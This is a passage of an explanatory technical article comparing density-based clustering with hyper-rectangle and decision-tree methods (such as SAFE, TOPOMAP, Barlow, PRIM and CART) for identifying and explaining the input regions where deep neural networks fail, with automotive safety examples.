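# Explaining where neural networks fail: density-based clusters compared with hyper-rectangles and decision trees

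## What a failure region is and what an explanation of errors should provide

A deep neural network (DNN) turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Training on examples sets the numbers inside those units. Engineers then run the network on a test set of inputs with known answers and count the mistakes. The count shows how often the network fails but not why. In failure analysis, researchers look for the kinds of input that lead to mistakes. Their tools fall into two families. One describes failures by ranges of named variables, for instance "brightness below 0.3 and head turned more than 40 degrees". The other groups similar failing inputs and leaves a person to work out what each group has in common.

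*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from the car industry. A camera inside the car photographs the driver, and a DNN classifies the driver's head pose as one of nine, such as straight, turned left or looking up. The researchers trained the network on 16,013 computer-generated pictures of heads and tested it on another 2,825. It misclassified 1,580 of the test pictures, for an accuracy of about 44%.

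A cause of failure is something many pictures share, and it is rarely clear from a single picture. If a network fails on a picture of a head turned to the left, lit from the right, with one eye out of view, the angle, the lighting or the missing eye could each be the cause. An engineer can tell which only by comparing the picture with other failures. Looking through 1,580 failures could take an afternoon, but comparing them all with one another would involve about 1.25 million pairs. Rare causes are the hardest to find, because an engineer may see three examples of one, hundreds of pictures apart, and never connect them. The tool SAFE sorted the 1,580 failures by similarity into 20 groups. In some groups, the head had turned so far that one eye disappeared. Others held poses close to the border between two classes, which the training pictures had hardly included.

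Overall accuracy can also hide a serious weakness. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes a gaze-detection network tested on simulated eyes. The simulator drew head angles evenly between two extremes, so very few test pictures showed a head turned all the way to one side, with one eye barely visible. A network could fail on nearly all of those pictures and still have high overall accuracy.

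### Who needs the causes

Safety analysts need them because they have to list the situations in which a product could become dangerous. In the car industry, the relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262, which includes *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*, covers hazards from malfunctioning equipment. But a system can misread a head pose even when the camera and chip work and the software runs as its developers wrote it. Such hazards fall more naturally under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers "functional insufficiencies", meaning shortcomings in what engineers specified or in how well the system performs. In its 2021 draft of the standard, ISO gives the inability to perceive the environment correctly as an example and says that the same concern applies to machine learning.

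Under ISO 21448, analysts look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that bring out such a shortcoming. The standard has separate clauses on known and unknown scenarios. A newer ISO specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), directly covers wrong outputs from AI components and includes a clause on safety analysis based on test results. Groups of failing test inputs are obvious material for that analysis.

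After finding the cause of a group of failures, an analyst still has to ask how often it occurs, how much harm it could do and what would prevent it. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical network that checks who is sitting in a car. One group of its failures shows child seats with a bag in them. These may be very common, but the result is a false alarm. A misread gaze could be worse, since the system might miss that the driver has stopped watching the road. For the child seats, engineers could retrain the network on more pictures of seats with objects in them or, if that fails, add a radar sensor.

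Developers instead use this information to choose new training data, because labelling pictures by hand is expensive. For the head-pose network, SAFE picked 154 of 4,103 new pictures because they resembled known failures, and only those 154 needed labels. Some causes of failure need other remedies. Fahmy and colleagues found a group of pictures of eyes looking straight ahead, but the gaze network had no output class for that direction. More pictures would not have helped until someone added that class.

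A useful explanation of errors has to separate their causes, including the rare ones, and present each in a form a person can recognise and name. It should also tell the analyst roughly how often the network fails when each cause is present, and give the developer a way to tell whether a new input belongs with the old failures.

### Regions, boxes and clusters

A failure-inducing input is one for which the DNN's output is wrong, or off by more than a set tolerance. A classifier's output is wrong when it picks the wrong class. A network that outputs positions needs a tolerance, which someone has to choose. For a network that locates 27 points on a face, engineers at IEE, the car-sensor supplier that worked with the researchers, suggested an average error of four pixels. A stricter tolerance would have counted more of the same network's outputs as failures, and perhaps led to different groups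 of failures.

To compare inputs, a method represents each one as a point in a feature space. The point's numerical coordinates may be named variables, such as the angle of the head or the position of the lamp in a simulator, or the few hundred unnamed numbers that a trained network outputs for each picture. A failure region is a part of the feature space where failures concentrate, and each method defines "concentrate" in its own way.

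Head poses can be plotted on two axes, with the horizontal axis showing how far the head turns to the side and the vertical axis showing how far it tilts up or down. The simulator that generated the head-pose pictures cuts each axis at −10° and +10°, so four straight lines divide the plane into nine cells, one for each pose. A hollow dot marks each picture the network got right, and a black dot marks each failure. Close to a line, a difference of one degree can change the right answer, so one would expect black dots to gather there. The 2023 study by Attaoui and colleagues offers some support. Of 865 failing head-pose images, 431 lay near the −10° line on one axis and 319 near the +10° line on the other, though some images may have been counted twice. Real data is messier, but suppose for simplicity that the black dots fill a narrow strip along each line and the hollow dots fill the rest.

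A hyper-rectangle, or box, is a region defined by lower and upper limits on one or more variables. In two dimensions, it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The strip from 8° to 12° of sideways turn, at any tilt, is a box with limits on only one variable.

A convex region contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Every box is convex, but so are discs and slanted ovals. The four strips together are not convex, because a segment from the middle of the left-hand strip to the middle of the right-hand one passes through the central cell, among the correct images (hollow dots). A single box around all the failures would also contain those images. Four boxes, one per strip, would describe the failures well.

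A cluster is a group of inputs, which the engineer receives as a list of members with no boundary marked. Density-based clustering forms these groups by linking neighbours in crowded areas and leaving out isolated points, so a cluster can follow a region of any shape. But because the four strips cross, the algorithm could link neighbours along all of them and return one cluster, where an engineer might have preferred four.

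A failure scenario is one identifiable cause of failure, such as a dark image or a hand over the face. A root-cause cluster is a group of failure-inducing inputs assumed to share one failure scenario. The algorithm establishes only that the inputs are similar, so a person has to judge whether the similarity explains the failures.

The maps in *DeepHyperion* (2021) are a published version of the two-variable picture. Each map is a grid whose cells stand for combinations of two features, with a darker colour for a higher probability of failure. For a network that reads handwritten digits, one map has a dark area where the digits are thin and lean to the left. Cells that the search never reached stay blank, and any map of failure regions can likewise cover only the inputs that somebody has tried.

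### What each family starts from

Rule and box methods take correct and failing inputs together and look for regions where the failure rate is high. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents Barlow, a tool that trains a decision tree to predict whether the network will fail. The tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, each about one variable. Barlow keeps the branches where failures are clearly more common than average and that contain a sizeable share of all failures. For example, a standard image classifier was wrong on 31% of pictures of purses. One of Barlow's features seemed to respond to the buckle. Where that feature was weak, the classifier was wrong on 42% of pictures, and those pictures accounted for 64% of all its failures on purses. *Density-based interpretable hypercube region partitioning for mixed numeric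 and categorical data* (2021) describes another tool that also starts from both correct and failing inputs, and uses decision trees to find slices of data where a classifier is less accurate than it is overall.

Clustering methods usually look for groups among the failures alone. SAFE and HUDD, the earlier tool from Fahmy and colleagues, both work this way. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) applies a density-based algorithm to mispredicted inputs and treats each cluster as one fault in the network. This gave between 85 and 187 clusters across six pairs of network and dataset.

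Clustering only the failing inputs makes rare causes of failure much easier to find. The gaze network in the SAFE study failed on 5,371 of 132,630 test images. A cause behind 50 of those failures would account for about 1% of the failing set but only 0.04% of the test set. However, a cluster of failures doesn't give a failure rate. If a cluster contains forty dark images, we know the network failed on those forty, but not whether it was tested on forty-one dark images or four thousand. Fahmy and colleagues had a related problem when they used clusters to select new images for retraining. Every new image has a nearest cluster, even if the network handles that image correctly, so they had to limit how many images each cluster could take.

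The families overlap. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (2022) presents SEDE, a tool that starts from real-world images on which a DNN failed and derives expressions describing the unsafe part of the input space.

### Measures, and the two meanings of "coverage"

Two measures apply to any region of the feature space:

- The failure rate of a region is the number of failing inputs in it divided by the number of all inputs in it, correct ones included.
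- Error coverage is the number of failing inputs in the region, or in a set of regions, divided by the number of all observed failures.

Suppose a network fails on 100 of the 1,000 images in a test set, a failure rate of 10%, and 80 of the failures are dark images. A box covering every image below a certain brightness contains 200 images, including these 80 failures and none of the other 20. Its failure rate is 80/200, or 40%, and its error coverage is 80/100, or 80%. Expanding the box to the whole test set raises error coverage to 100% but lowers the failure rate to 10%, while shrinking it to a single failing image raises the failure rate to 100% but lowers error coverage to 1%. Because a box can score high on either measure and still explain little, Singla and colleagues set a minimum for both.

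Three more measures, which Attaoui and colleagues defined in their 2023 study, judge clusters against known failure scenarios:

- Purity is the largest share of a cluster's members that belong to a single failure scenario.
- Scenario coverage is the share of known failure scenarios that at least one cluster captures.
- The redundancy ratio is the number of clusters divided by the number of failure scenarios they cover.

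Whether a cluster captures a scenario depends on what share of its images must show that scenario. The researchers required a majority when they set out their questions, but at least 90% in their main measurements. A cluster of eight hand images and two dark ones has a purity of 80%, so it captures the hand scenario only under the majority rule.

Purity, scenario coverage and redundancy all require knowing the true cause of each failure. The researchers knew the causes because they took images that the network had classified correctly and spoiled them in a known way, for example by darkening them or drawing a mask over the mouth. Engineers usually don't have this information for ordinary failures, so these three measures are mainly useful for comparing methods in experiments. Failure rate and error coverage need only a test set with correct answers.

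Papers often write plain "coverage" for either of two quantities. For Singla and colleagues it is a share of errors, and for Attaoui and colleagues a share of scenarios. The two can point in opposite directions. Here are three possible results for the 100 failures above:

| Result | Error coverage | Scenario coverage | Average purity | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster with all 80 dark images | 80% | 33% | 100% | 1.0 |
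| Four clusters of five images each: two dark, one hand, one blurred | 20% | 100% | 100% | 1.3 |
| 100 clusters of one image each | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33.3 |

A developer who wants to raise accuracy quickly might be content with the single large cluster, since it accounts for most of the errors. The four small clusters would be more useful to a safety analyst because they cover every cause, even though they leave out 80 of the 100 failures. The hundred single-image clusters score perfectly on everything except redundancy, but the engineer still has to examine the same 100 images one by one.

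## Choosing the space in which to look for failures

The 80 dark images in that example fill a box only if brightness is one of the coordinates. If an engineer instead compares the images by the output of a network trained to recognise objects in any light, the dark images could be scattered among the bright ones, and then no method would find them as a group. The choice of feature space therefore comes first, because it determines which failures are close together and whether a box around them would mean anything to a reader.

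### Variables with names

The easiest coordinates to interpret are those recorded deliberately, such as a simulator's settings or the time and exposure a camera stores with each picture. A box in these coordinates translates directly into words.

Ordinary photographs rarely come with such records, so someone has to decide what to measure and how. The maps in DeepHyperion use hand-defined features such as the brightness and slant of a digit or, for a self-driving car, the curve of the road and the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025) object in *TOPOMAP* that defining features by hand takes a lot of work and expert knowledge. It also limits what an analyst can find. If nobody recorded whether the driver was wearing glasses, no box can describe the failures that glasses cause.

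### Features from trained networks

A trained network can supply coordinates for any image. Engineers often take one trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, and use the numbers it computes just before it classifies the object. Attaoui and colleagues tried four such networks. VGG-16 turns a picture into 512 numbers, while ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception each produce 2,048. The researchers also fine-tuned these networks by freezing the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, and retraining the later ones on images from the task.

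An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from that list. These numbers serve as the picture's coordinates. The autoencoder may drop any detail it doesn't need to rebuild the picture, and Attaoui and colleagues give skin colour as an example. If the network under test failed more often on dark skin, clusters built from an autoencoder that dropped skin colour could hide that pattern.

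Both kinds of feature describe only the picture, whereas heatmaps of neuron relevance describe how the network under test processed it. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces these heatmaps by starting from the network's output for one image and working backwards, dividing the output score among the neurons that contributed to it. HUDD measures how far apart two images are by comparing their heatmaps entry by entry. It clusters the failures once for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. The heatmaps can be large. For one layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, each has 43,264 entries (169 × 256). Computing them also requires access to the inside of the network, which a supplier may not give.

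None of these axes has a name. A box like "feature 312 between 0.4 and 0.9" may enclose the failures, but an engineer learns nothing from it until someone works out what feature 312 responds to, as Barlow's users do by looking at pictures. Clusters avoid much of this difficulty because the engineer can look at their members and ignore the coordinates.

### Why distances tell less in high dimensions

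Suppose each point has d coordinates, all independent random numbers between 0 and 1. For two such points, the squared difference in one coordinate has an average of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. The squared distance is the sum of d of these terms, so its average is d/6 and its standard deviation is √(7d/180), or about 1.18/√d times the average. With two coordinates, the standard deviation is 84% of the average, and some pairs are much closer than others. With 2,048 coordinates, it is 2.6%, and nearly all pairs are about 18.5 apart. An algorithm that links points closer than a set distance would then have little variation in distance to separate them by. Setting that distance slightly too low would leave every point unlinked, and setting it slightly too high would join them all.

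Real features are not independent, so the problem is usually milder. A related problem is "hubness", where a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) checked for hubness in networks that represent each input by 768 or 1,024 numbers, and found only mild cases in most of the domains studied.

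### Reducing the dimensions with PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and so on. It keeps the first few directions and records each point's position along them. A common rule is to keep enough directions to account for 90% of the variance. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) needed 140 directions for photographs of dogs, but only 30 for pictures of military vehicles cropped from three videos. Attaoui and colleagues kept ten because ten gave the best-separated clusters in a trial on the head-pose images.

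PCA can shorten the distances between points but never lengthen them, so it can make two groups overlap but can't split one. Failures with a rare cause are the most likely to be merged with others, because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance and a small group adds little. If 1% of the failures sit at a distance D from the rest along some direction, they contribute a variance of about 0.01D². Two equal halves at the same distance would contribute 0.25D², or 25 times as much. PCA may well discard the direction that separates the rare failures from the rest.

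### Reducing the dimensions with UMAP

Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP), which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced in *UMAP*, tries to preserve neighbourhoods. It works in four steps:

1. For each point, find the k nearest neighbours, for example 15.
2. Give each neighbour a link strength of exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where d is its distance and ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The scale σ differs from point to point, and UMAP sets it so that each point's strengths add up to log₂ k.
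3. Where two points have links to each other with strengths a and b, combine them into a single strength, a + b − ab.
4. Place the points in a space of few dimensions, then repeatedly pull linked points together and push randomly chosen points apart.

Points in different groups share few links, so little offsets the force pushing them apart, and the gaps between groups widen. UMAP plots therefore tend to show clearly separated clusters.

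Step 2 discards most of the information about density. Suppose the data contains a tight group of failures and, far away, an exact copy of it enlarged ten times. In the copy, d, ρ and σ are all ten times larger, so every link strength is the same as in the original. UMAP will draw the two groups with about the same spacing.

This can help or hurt a density-based algorithm. DBSCAN, a widely used one, applies a single linking distance to all the data, so it benefits when sparse and crowded groups end up equally spaced. But UMAP always gives a point's link to its nearest neighbour a strength of 1, however far away that neighbour is. It therefore pulls in even a failure unlike any other, and the algorithm may then count that failure as a member of a cluster when it should have left it out.

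The UMAP documentation's *Using UMAP for Clustering* calls clustering on UMAP's output "somewhat controversial" and warns that UMAP can also split a real group into pieces. When k is small, UMAP can even produce groups that don't exist in the data. McInnes and colleagues got apparent structure from points scattered at random through a cube. The documentation still defends UMAP as a first step before density-based clustering, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends HDBSCAN, an extension of DBSCAN that handles varying density. *Better Preserving Local Density with DensMAP* describes a variant of UMAP that keeps some information about relative density. Attaoui and colleagues used ordinary UMAP to reduce their data to two dimensions despite its loss of density information, and it was part of their best-performing combination.

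### Shape depends on the representation

The four strips of head-pose failures described earlier do not form a convex set in the space of the two angles. Without changing the network or its mistakes, we can replace the two angles with one variable, the distance to the nearest dividing line. The failures then fill the interval from 0° to 2°, which is convex and is also a box.

The reverse can also happen. If a network fails whenever a lamp is between two and three metres from the driver, the failures form a box when plotted by distance and direction, but a ring on a floor plan. If it fails when the lamp is within 10° of straight ahead, and directions run from 0° (straight ahead) to 360°, the region splits into two, at opposite ends of the scale.

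Linear maps, such as rotations, stretches and projections, keep a convex region convex because they turn straight segments into straight segments (or single points). But the region may stop being a box. If a square is turned by 45°, its sides no longer follow the axes, so it can't be described with one pair of limits per variable. PCA is a linear map with a shift, so it preserves convexity but usually turns boxes into shapes that are no longer aligned with the axes. UMAP and the layers of a neural network are nonlinear and can bend, split or join regions.

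It therefore makes little sense to call a cause of failure convex without saying in which space. To measure convexity inside networks, Tětková and colleagues took two inputs that the network put in the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points between them in a given layer. They then counted how many of the ten points the remaining layers put in that class too. Class regions were approximately convex in models of images, sound, movement and text, and generally became more so with fine-tuning. In the last layer they are exactly convex, because the final step picks the class by comparing linear scores.

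Failure regions, however, can have any shape. They are the parts of these class regions where the correct answer is a different class.

### Image and language models as a source of features

Recent work often takes its coordinates from vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to give a picture and its caption similar coordinates. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares CLIP with DINO, a model trained without captions, using pairs of images whose coordinates are very similar in one model but not in the other. CLIP tends to match pictures that show the same kind of object or contain the same text, even when the style differs, while DINO tends to match pictures that look alike.

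Either kind of similarity can miss the property an engineer cares about. In *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026), 300 video frames of students formed groups in CLIP's feature space according to who was in them. Every group contained all four levels of engagement, which the model was supposed to recognise.

Alblas and colleagues tried to remove the dominant object by subtracting the average coordinates of its class from those of each image. This worked on dog photographs, which no longer grouped by breed. Applying UMAP and HDBSCAN to all 887 test images, whether classified correctly or not, gave nine clusters, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs on furniture. In one cluster of blurry, cluttered pictures, the breed classifier was right only 71% of the time, compared with 90% overall. But that cluster had 14 images, so the finding is based on four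 mistakes. HDBSCAN did not assign 53% of the images to any cluster.

The method did less well on military vehicles, where the clusters mostly matched the three videos the pictures came from. The researchers could have found each picture's source video in the file records without clustering.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) requires a network that first scores concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then bases its answer on those scores. It clusters the errors by concept score, so every coordinate already has a name, but someone has to supply the concepts and build the network this way from the start. For language models, *ProbeLLM* (2026) adds the model's answer and the result of checking it to the coordinates, so that questions the model gets wrong in similar ways end up closer together.

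### TOPOMAP: a network as a stand-in for a human judge

An engineer needs some way to compare so many options, and De Vita and colleagues used a DNN to do this. They combined several dimensionality reduction methods, including PCA and UMAP, with four clustering algorithms, and applied each combination to all inputs, correct and failing. They left out features from pretrained networks because the result would then also depend on how well those networks were trained.

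For each combination, they trained a new DNN to look at an original input and predict its cluster. If the DNN can do this for inputs it hasn't seen, the clusters presumably differ in some recognisable way. For every pair of clusters, they worked out the share of each cluster's inputs that the DNN placed correctly, ignoring any it assigned to a third cluster, and averaged the two shares. A combination's score is the result for its worst pair. These combinations won on the six datasets:

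| Dataset | Reduction | Clustering | Clusters | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | SVD | K-means | 90 | 94% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | PCA | K-means | 40 | 92% |
| Voices of five politicians | t-SNE | K-means | 40 | 44% |
| News articles | PCA | BIRCH | 138 | 68% |
| Road images for steering | t-SNE | BIRCH | 9 | 99% |
| Simulated eyes | LDA | K-means | 27 | 92% |

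SVD and LDA are linear methods like PCA, and t-SNE is a neighbour-based method like UMAP. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, and BIRCH merges small groups into larger ones. No combination performed best on every dataset, and none of the best combinations used UMAP or HDBSCAN. On the voice recordings, even the best combination had a pair of clusters that the DNN separated less well than random guessing would.

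The choices also did not match the ranking by silhouette score, a standard measure of how compact and well separated clusters are. The winning choice on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. Alblas and colleagues had picked UMAP and HDBSCAN because they gave the highest silhouette score. But UMAP tends to produce compact, separate clusters anyway, so a high score after UMAP is weak evidence that the clusters are meaningful.

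De Vita and colleagues recruited 80 participants to test whether people agreed with the DNN. For each pair of clusters, a participant saw 15 examples from each and then sorted new images between the two, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. On digits, people were right 67% of the time and the DNN 92%, with a correlation of 0.74 between them across pairs. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 62% and 86%, and the correlation of 0.35 was not statistically significant. The DNN seems to predict fairly well which digit clusters people find hard to tell apart, but it also detects differences that they miss. Part of the gap may arise because the DNN learned from the whole training set, while people saw only a few examples.

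The researchers then tested whether failures gather in particular clusters. They used deliberately flawed versions of each network, such as ones trained with a bad learning rate. They added clusters one at a time, starting with those richest in inputs that the flawed version got wrong more often than the original, until the flawed version performed significantly worse than the original. On average, the added clusters contained about 9% of the test inputs. Random selections of the same size exposed the flaw 65% of the time.

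The comparison favours TOPOMAP, because its clusters were chosen with the failures already known, and more were added until they succeeded. It shows that failures are concentrated in a few clusters, but an engineer would still have to find out which ones. The advantage also varied a lot between datasets, and on the simulated eyes random selection already exposed the flaws 99% of the time.

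## Describing failures with boxes and decision trees

Box methods use the failures to place their boundaries, whereas TOPOMAP clusters the inputs without regard to which ones fail. Two common algorithms are decision trees, which split the whole feature space into boxes, and PRIM, which shrinks a single box around the failures.

To see how boxes and decision trees work, suppose an engineer tests a network on 1,000 images spread evenly over two variables, light and head angle, each scaled from 0 to 1. The network fails on exactly the 100 images with light below 0.2 and angle above 0.5.

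### How a decision tree finds a box

The standard algorithm for building decision trees is CART (classification and regression trees). It starts with all 1,000 images and looks for the yes-or-no question about one variable that best separates failures from correct images. To compare questions, it needs a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share p of a group fails, its Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is 0 when every image fails or none does, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them fail. *Tree-Based Classifiers* gives the gain from splitting a group in two as

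i(p) − (π_L · i(p_L) + π_R · i(p_R)),

where i is the impurity, p_L and p_R are the failure rates of the two parts, and π_L and π_R are the shares of images that go to each. CART tries every variable and every threshold and makes the split with the largest gain. For the full set, p is 0.1 and the impurity is 0.18. Four of the candidates are:

| Split at | Failures below | Failures above | Average impurity | Gain |
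|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light 0.1 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 0.144 | 0.036 |
| Light 0.2 | 100 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Light 0.3 | 100 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 0.133 | 0.047 |
| Angle 0.5 | 0 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.160 | 0.020 |

CART first splits the images at light 0.2. The network is correct on all 800 brighter images, so CART doesn't split them further. It splits the 200 darker ones at angle 0.5, which separates the failures perfectly. Along the branch leading to the failures, the failure rate rises from 10% to 50% and then to 100%.

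Impurity works better here than counting mistakes. Before the first split, the best single guess ("correct" for every image) is wrong 100 times. After the split, the best guess for each part is still wrong 100 times in total, so the split would seem useless if we only counted mistakes.

Every leaf of the tree is a box, because the path to it is a list of limits on single variables that must all hold. If the path has several limits on the same variable, the tightest ones apply, and a variable the path never tests keeps its full range. The leaves don't overlap, and together they fill the space.

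Without a stopping rule, CART would keep splitting until every leaf was pure, and one mislabelled image could get its own box. *Building a decision tree* lists the usual limits: a maximum depth, a minimum number of images in a group before CART may split it, and a minimum gain. Depth also limits the length of the rules, so a tree of depth three gives rules with at most three conditions.

### Peeling a box with PRIM

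The patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher introduced in 1999, removes much less data at each step. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART*, describe its three stages:

1. **Peeling.** Start with a box around all the images. For each variable, consider cutting off the lowest or the highest share α of the images still in the box. Make whichever cut leaves the highest failure rate inside. Repeat until the box holds only a set minimum share of the images.
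2. **Pasting.** Try adding small strips back on each side, and continue as long as the failure rate inside does not fall.
3. **Covering.** To find another box, remove the images in the finished one from the data and start again.

With α = 0.1, the first peel in the example has four candidates. The darkest tenth of the images contains 50 failures, and the tenth with the largest angles contains 20. The brightest tenth and the tenth with the smallest angles contain none, so removing either raises the failure rate from 10% to 100/900, or 11.1%.

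PRIM can make 21 such peels without losing a failure, 15 from the bright end and 6 from the small angles. Each peel keeps 90% of the images, so getting from 1,000 to 100 takes ln 0.1 / ln 0.9, or about 22 peels. After the 22nd, about 97% of the images left in the box fail, but 4 of the 100 failures are outside it. One more peel leaves 89 images, all of them failures. Pasting strips of 1% then extends the box to about 99 images without including a correct one.

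### Why a slower search helps with noisy data

The tree found this box in two steps, so PRIM's extra work has no benefit on clean data. But real failures rarely have such sharp edges, and chance can then put a threshold in the wrong place. If each split halves the data, a tree goes from 1,000 images to 100 in only about three splits, and a bad split affects everything below it. A bad peel in PRIM removes at most a tenth of the box, later peels can still improve the other sides, and pasting can restore some of what was lost.

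But a very small α leaves too few images in each strip to measure its failure rate reliably. If PRIM starts with N images, the next strip after j peels contains α(1 − α)^j N of them. In the example, the first strip has 100 images and the 22nd has about 11. If the true failure rate in a strip is μ, the rate measured on n images has a standard error of √(μ(1 − μ)/n). For μ = 0.5, that is 5 percentage points with 100 images and 15 with 11. With α = 0.01, even the first strip would have only ten images and a standard error of 16 points, so PRIM's cuts would depend largely on chance. Ott and Hapfelmeier give 0.05 to 0.1 as the usual range for α.

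They also compared PRIM and CART on simulated data with 250, 500 or 1,000 points and six variables, two of which affected the outcome. The average outcome was higher inside one or two hidden boxes than elsewhere, by zero to three times the standard deviation of the noise. PRIM recovered the boxes better when there were few points, a weak signal or two boxes to find, and CART did better in simpler cases. The outcome was continuous, so the results may not carry over exactly to data where the outcome is only failure or success.

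PRIM also leaves more to the user, who has to choose among the successively smaller boxes it keeps. Policy analysts use PRIM to find the conditions under which a plan fails, and *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes the three measures they weigh. "Coverage" is error coverage, and "density" is the failure rate, unrelated to the density in density-based clustering. "Interpretability" is usually the number of limits that define the box, and fewer is better.

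### Barlow: trees over a network's own features

The example assumed that someone had already measured light and angle, but Barlow has to start with unnamed features. Singla and colleagues took them from a robust network, which is trained to answer correctly even when someone has slightly altered a picture to mislead it. Features from such networks are easier to interpret. When an algorithm alters an image to strengthen one of them, recognisable objects tend to appear, such as the buckle on a purse. The features can also be used to test a different network, but then they describe the pictures and may play no part in how the tested network reaches its answers.

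Barlow builds a separate tree for each ImageNet class. It first picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the network fails, then grows a tree at most three splits deep. In the main experiments, a leaf counted as a failure mode if its failure rate was more than 10 percentage points above the class average and it contained more than 20% of the class's failures. The purse leaf described earlier only just qualified, at 10.9 points above the average.

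If used for prediction, the purse tree would never predict a failure, because most images in both leaves are classified correctly. Singla and colleagues therefore scored trees by multiplying each leaf's failure rate by its error coverage and adding up the results. The purse tree scores 34.3%, compared with 30.9% for no tree. The perfect tree for light and angle would score 100%.

For a standard image classifier, trees with a single question produced a qualifying leaf in 60% of the 1,000 classes, and trees of depth three did so in 90%. Those trees grouped images by their correct label, which shows what the network misses. Grouping images by the network's answer, which shows its false alarms, lowered the figures to 21% and 65%.

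The researchers used ImageNet's training images because there are about 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. But networks usually make fewer mistakes on images they were trained on, and those mistakes may differ from the ones they make on new images. Also, when a leaf is picked for its high failure rate, part of that rate is usually due to chance. An engineer should measure the rate again on new images before relying on it.

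Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for. When fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each looked at trees for two classes, all could describe the features for at least one class, but only ten could do so for both. Some features seemed to stand for two things at once, such as sky and wires.

### Trees that guide a simulator

With a simulator, the variables already have names, and an engineer can generate new inputs in any region the tree identifies. Working with engineers at IEE, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) tested an emergency-braking system this way in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*. Nine variables define each scenario, including the shape of the road, the weather, and the pedestrian's speed and direction. A scenario is critical if the system detects the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty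 but the car still hits them at over 30 km/h.

One simulation takes about 1.2 minutes, so the researchers could try only a small part of the input space. Their method alternates between searching and building trees. A genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the most dangerous scenarios found so far, runs for five rounds. CART then builds a single tree from all the scenarios simulated up to that point. For the next five rounds, the genetic algorithm searches only inside leaves where more than half of the scenarios are critical.

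One early tree began with 1,200 scenarios, of which 21% were critical. On curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres, 41% were critical. Two more splits, on the pedestrian's speed and direction, raised the share to 51% and then 69%. The resulting leaf covered a quarter of the input space and held about 63% of the critical scenarios.

Over 15 runs of 24 hours each, the search with trees found 731 distinct critical scenarios, compared with 411 for the genetic algorithm alone. The critical regions shrank from an average of 17.2% of the input space in the first trees to 3.5% in the last. The researchers set CART not to split any group with less than 10% of the data, to avoid leaves based on a handful of scenarios.

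The search deliberately produces more scenarios near the failures it has already found, so a leaf can contain many critical scenarios that would be rare in an even sample. The percentages in the leaves are therefore not the failure rates an analyst needs. The researchers also measured how well the trees fitted on the same scenarios they had used to build them.

The rules were still useful for debugging. In early results, curved roads did not show up as critical. The researchers traced this to an error in the sensor's estimate of the time to collision, which had caused them to label some crashes as harmless.

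### Testing a rule on new images

In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) tested failure rules for a network that finds cars in images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A short program described each traffic situation and the range of each variable, such as the time of day or a car's model and colour. The researchers derived the rules from 950 images per situation. To test each rule, they added it to the program as a constraint and generated 500 new images that satisfied it.

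| Situation | Failure rate without a rule | With the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car crossing a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging, with the sun in front | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| One car cutting in, another over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% |

In the traffic-island situation, the best rule required the other car to be one particular model and within 8.84 metres. This was unexpected because a nearby car would seem easier to detect.

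A decision tree gave the best rule in only one of the four situations. In the other three, the best rule came from anchors, a method that starts from a single image and looks for conditions under which similar images nearly always get the same result. Anchors tend to give small boxes with high failure rates. On a separate test set, the failure rules from both methods covered very few of the errors, and in some cases none. An engineer could use these rules to produce more failing images, but they leave most of the failures unexplained.

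The rule for the car cutting in limits six variables: the models of three cars, the green and blue values of one car's colour, and the red value of another's. The failure rate on new images was more than five times the original, so the rule seems to describe a real pattern, even though so many limits would suggest a coincidence in the data. An engineer can't tell from the rule why the failures happen, though perhaps these colours blend into that particular background.

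### Grids of cells

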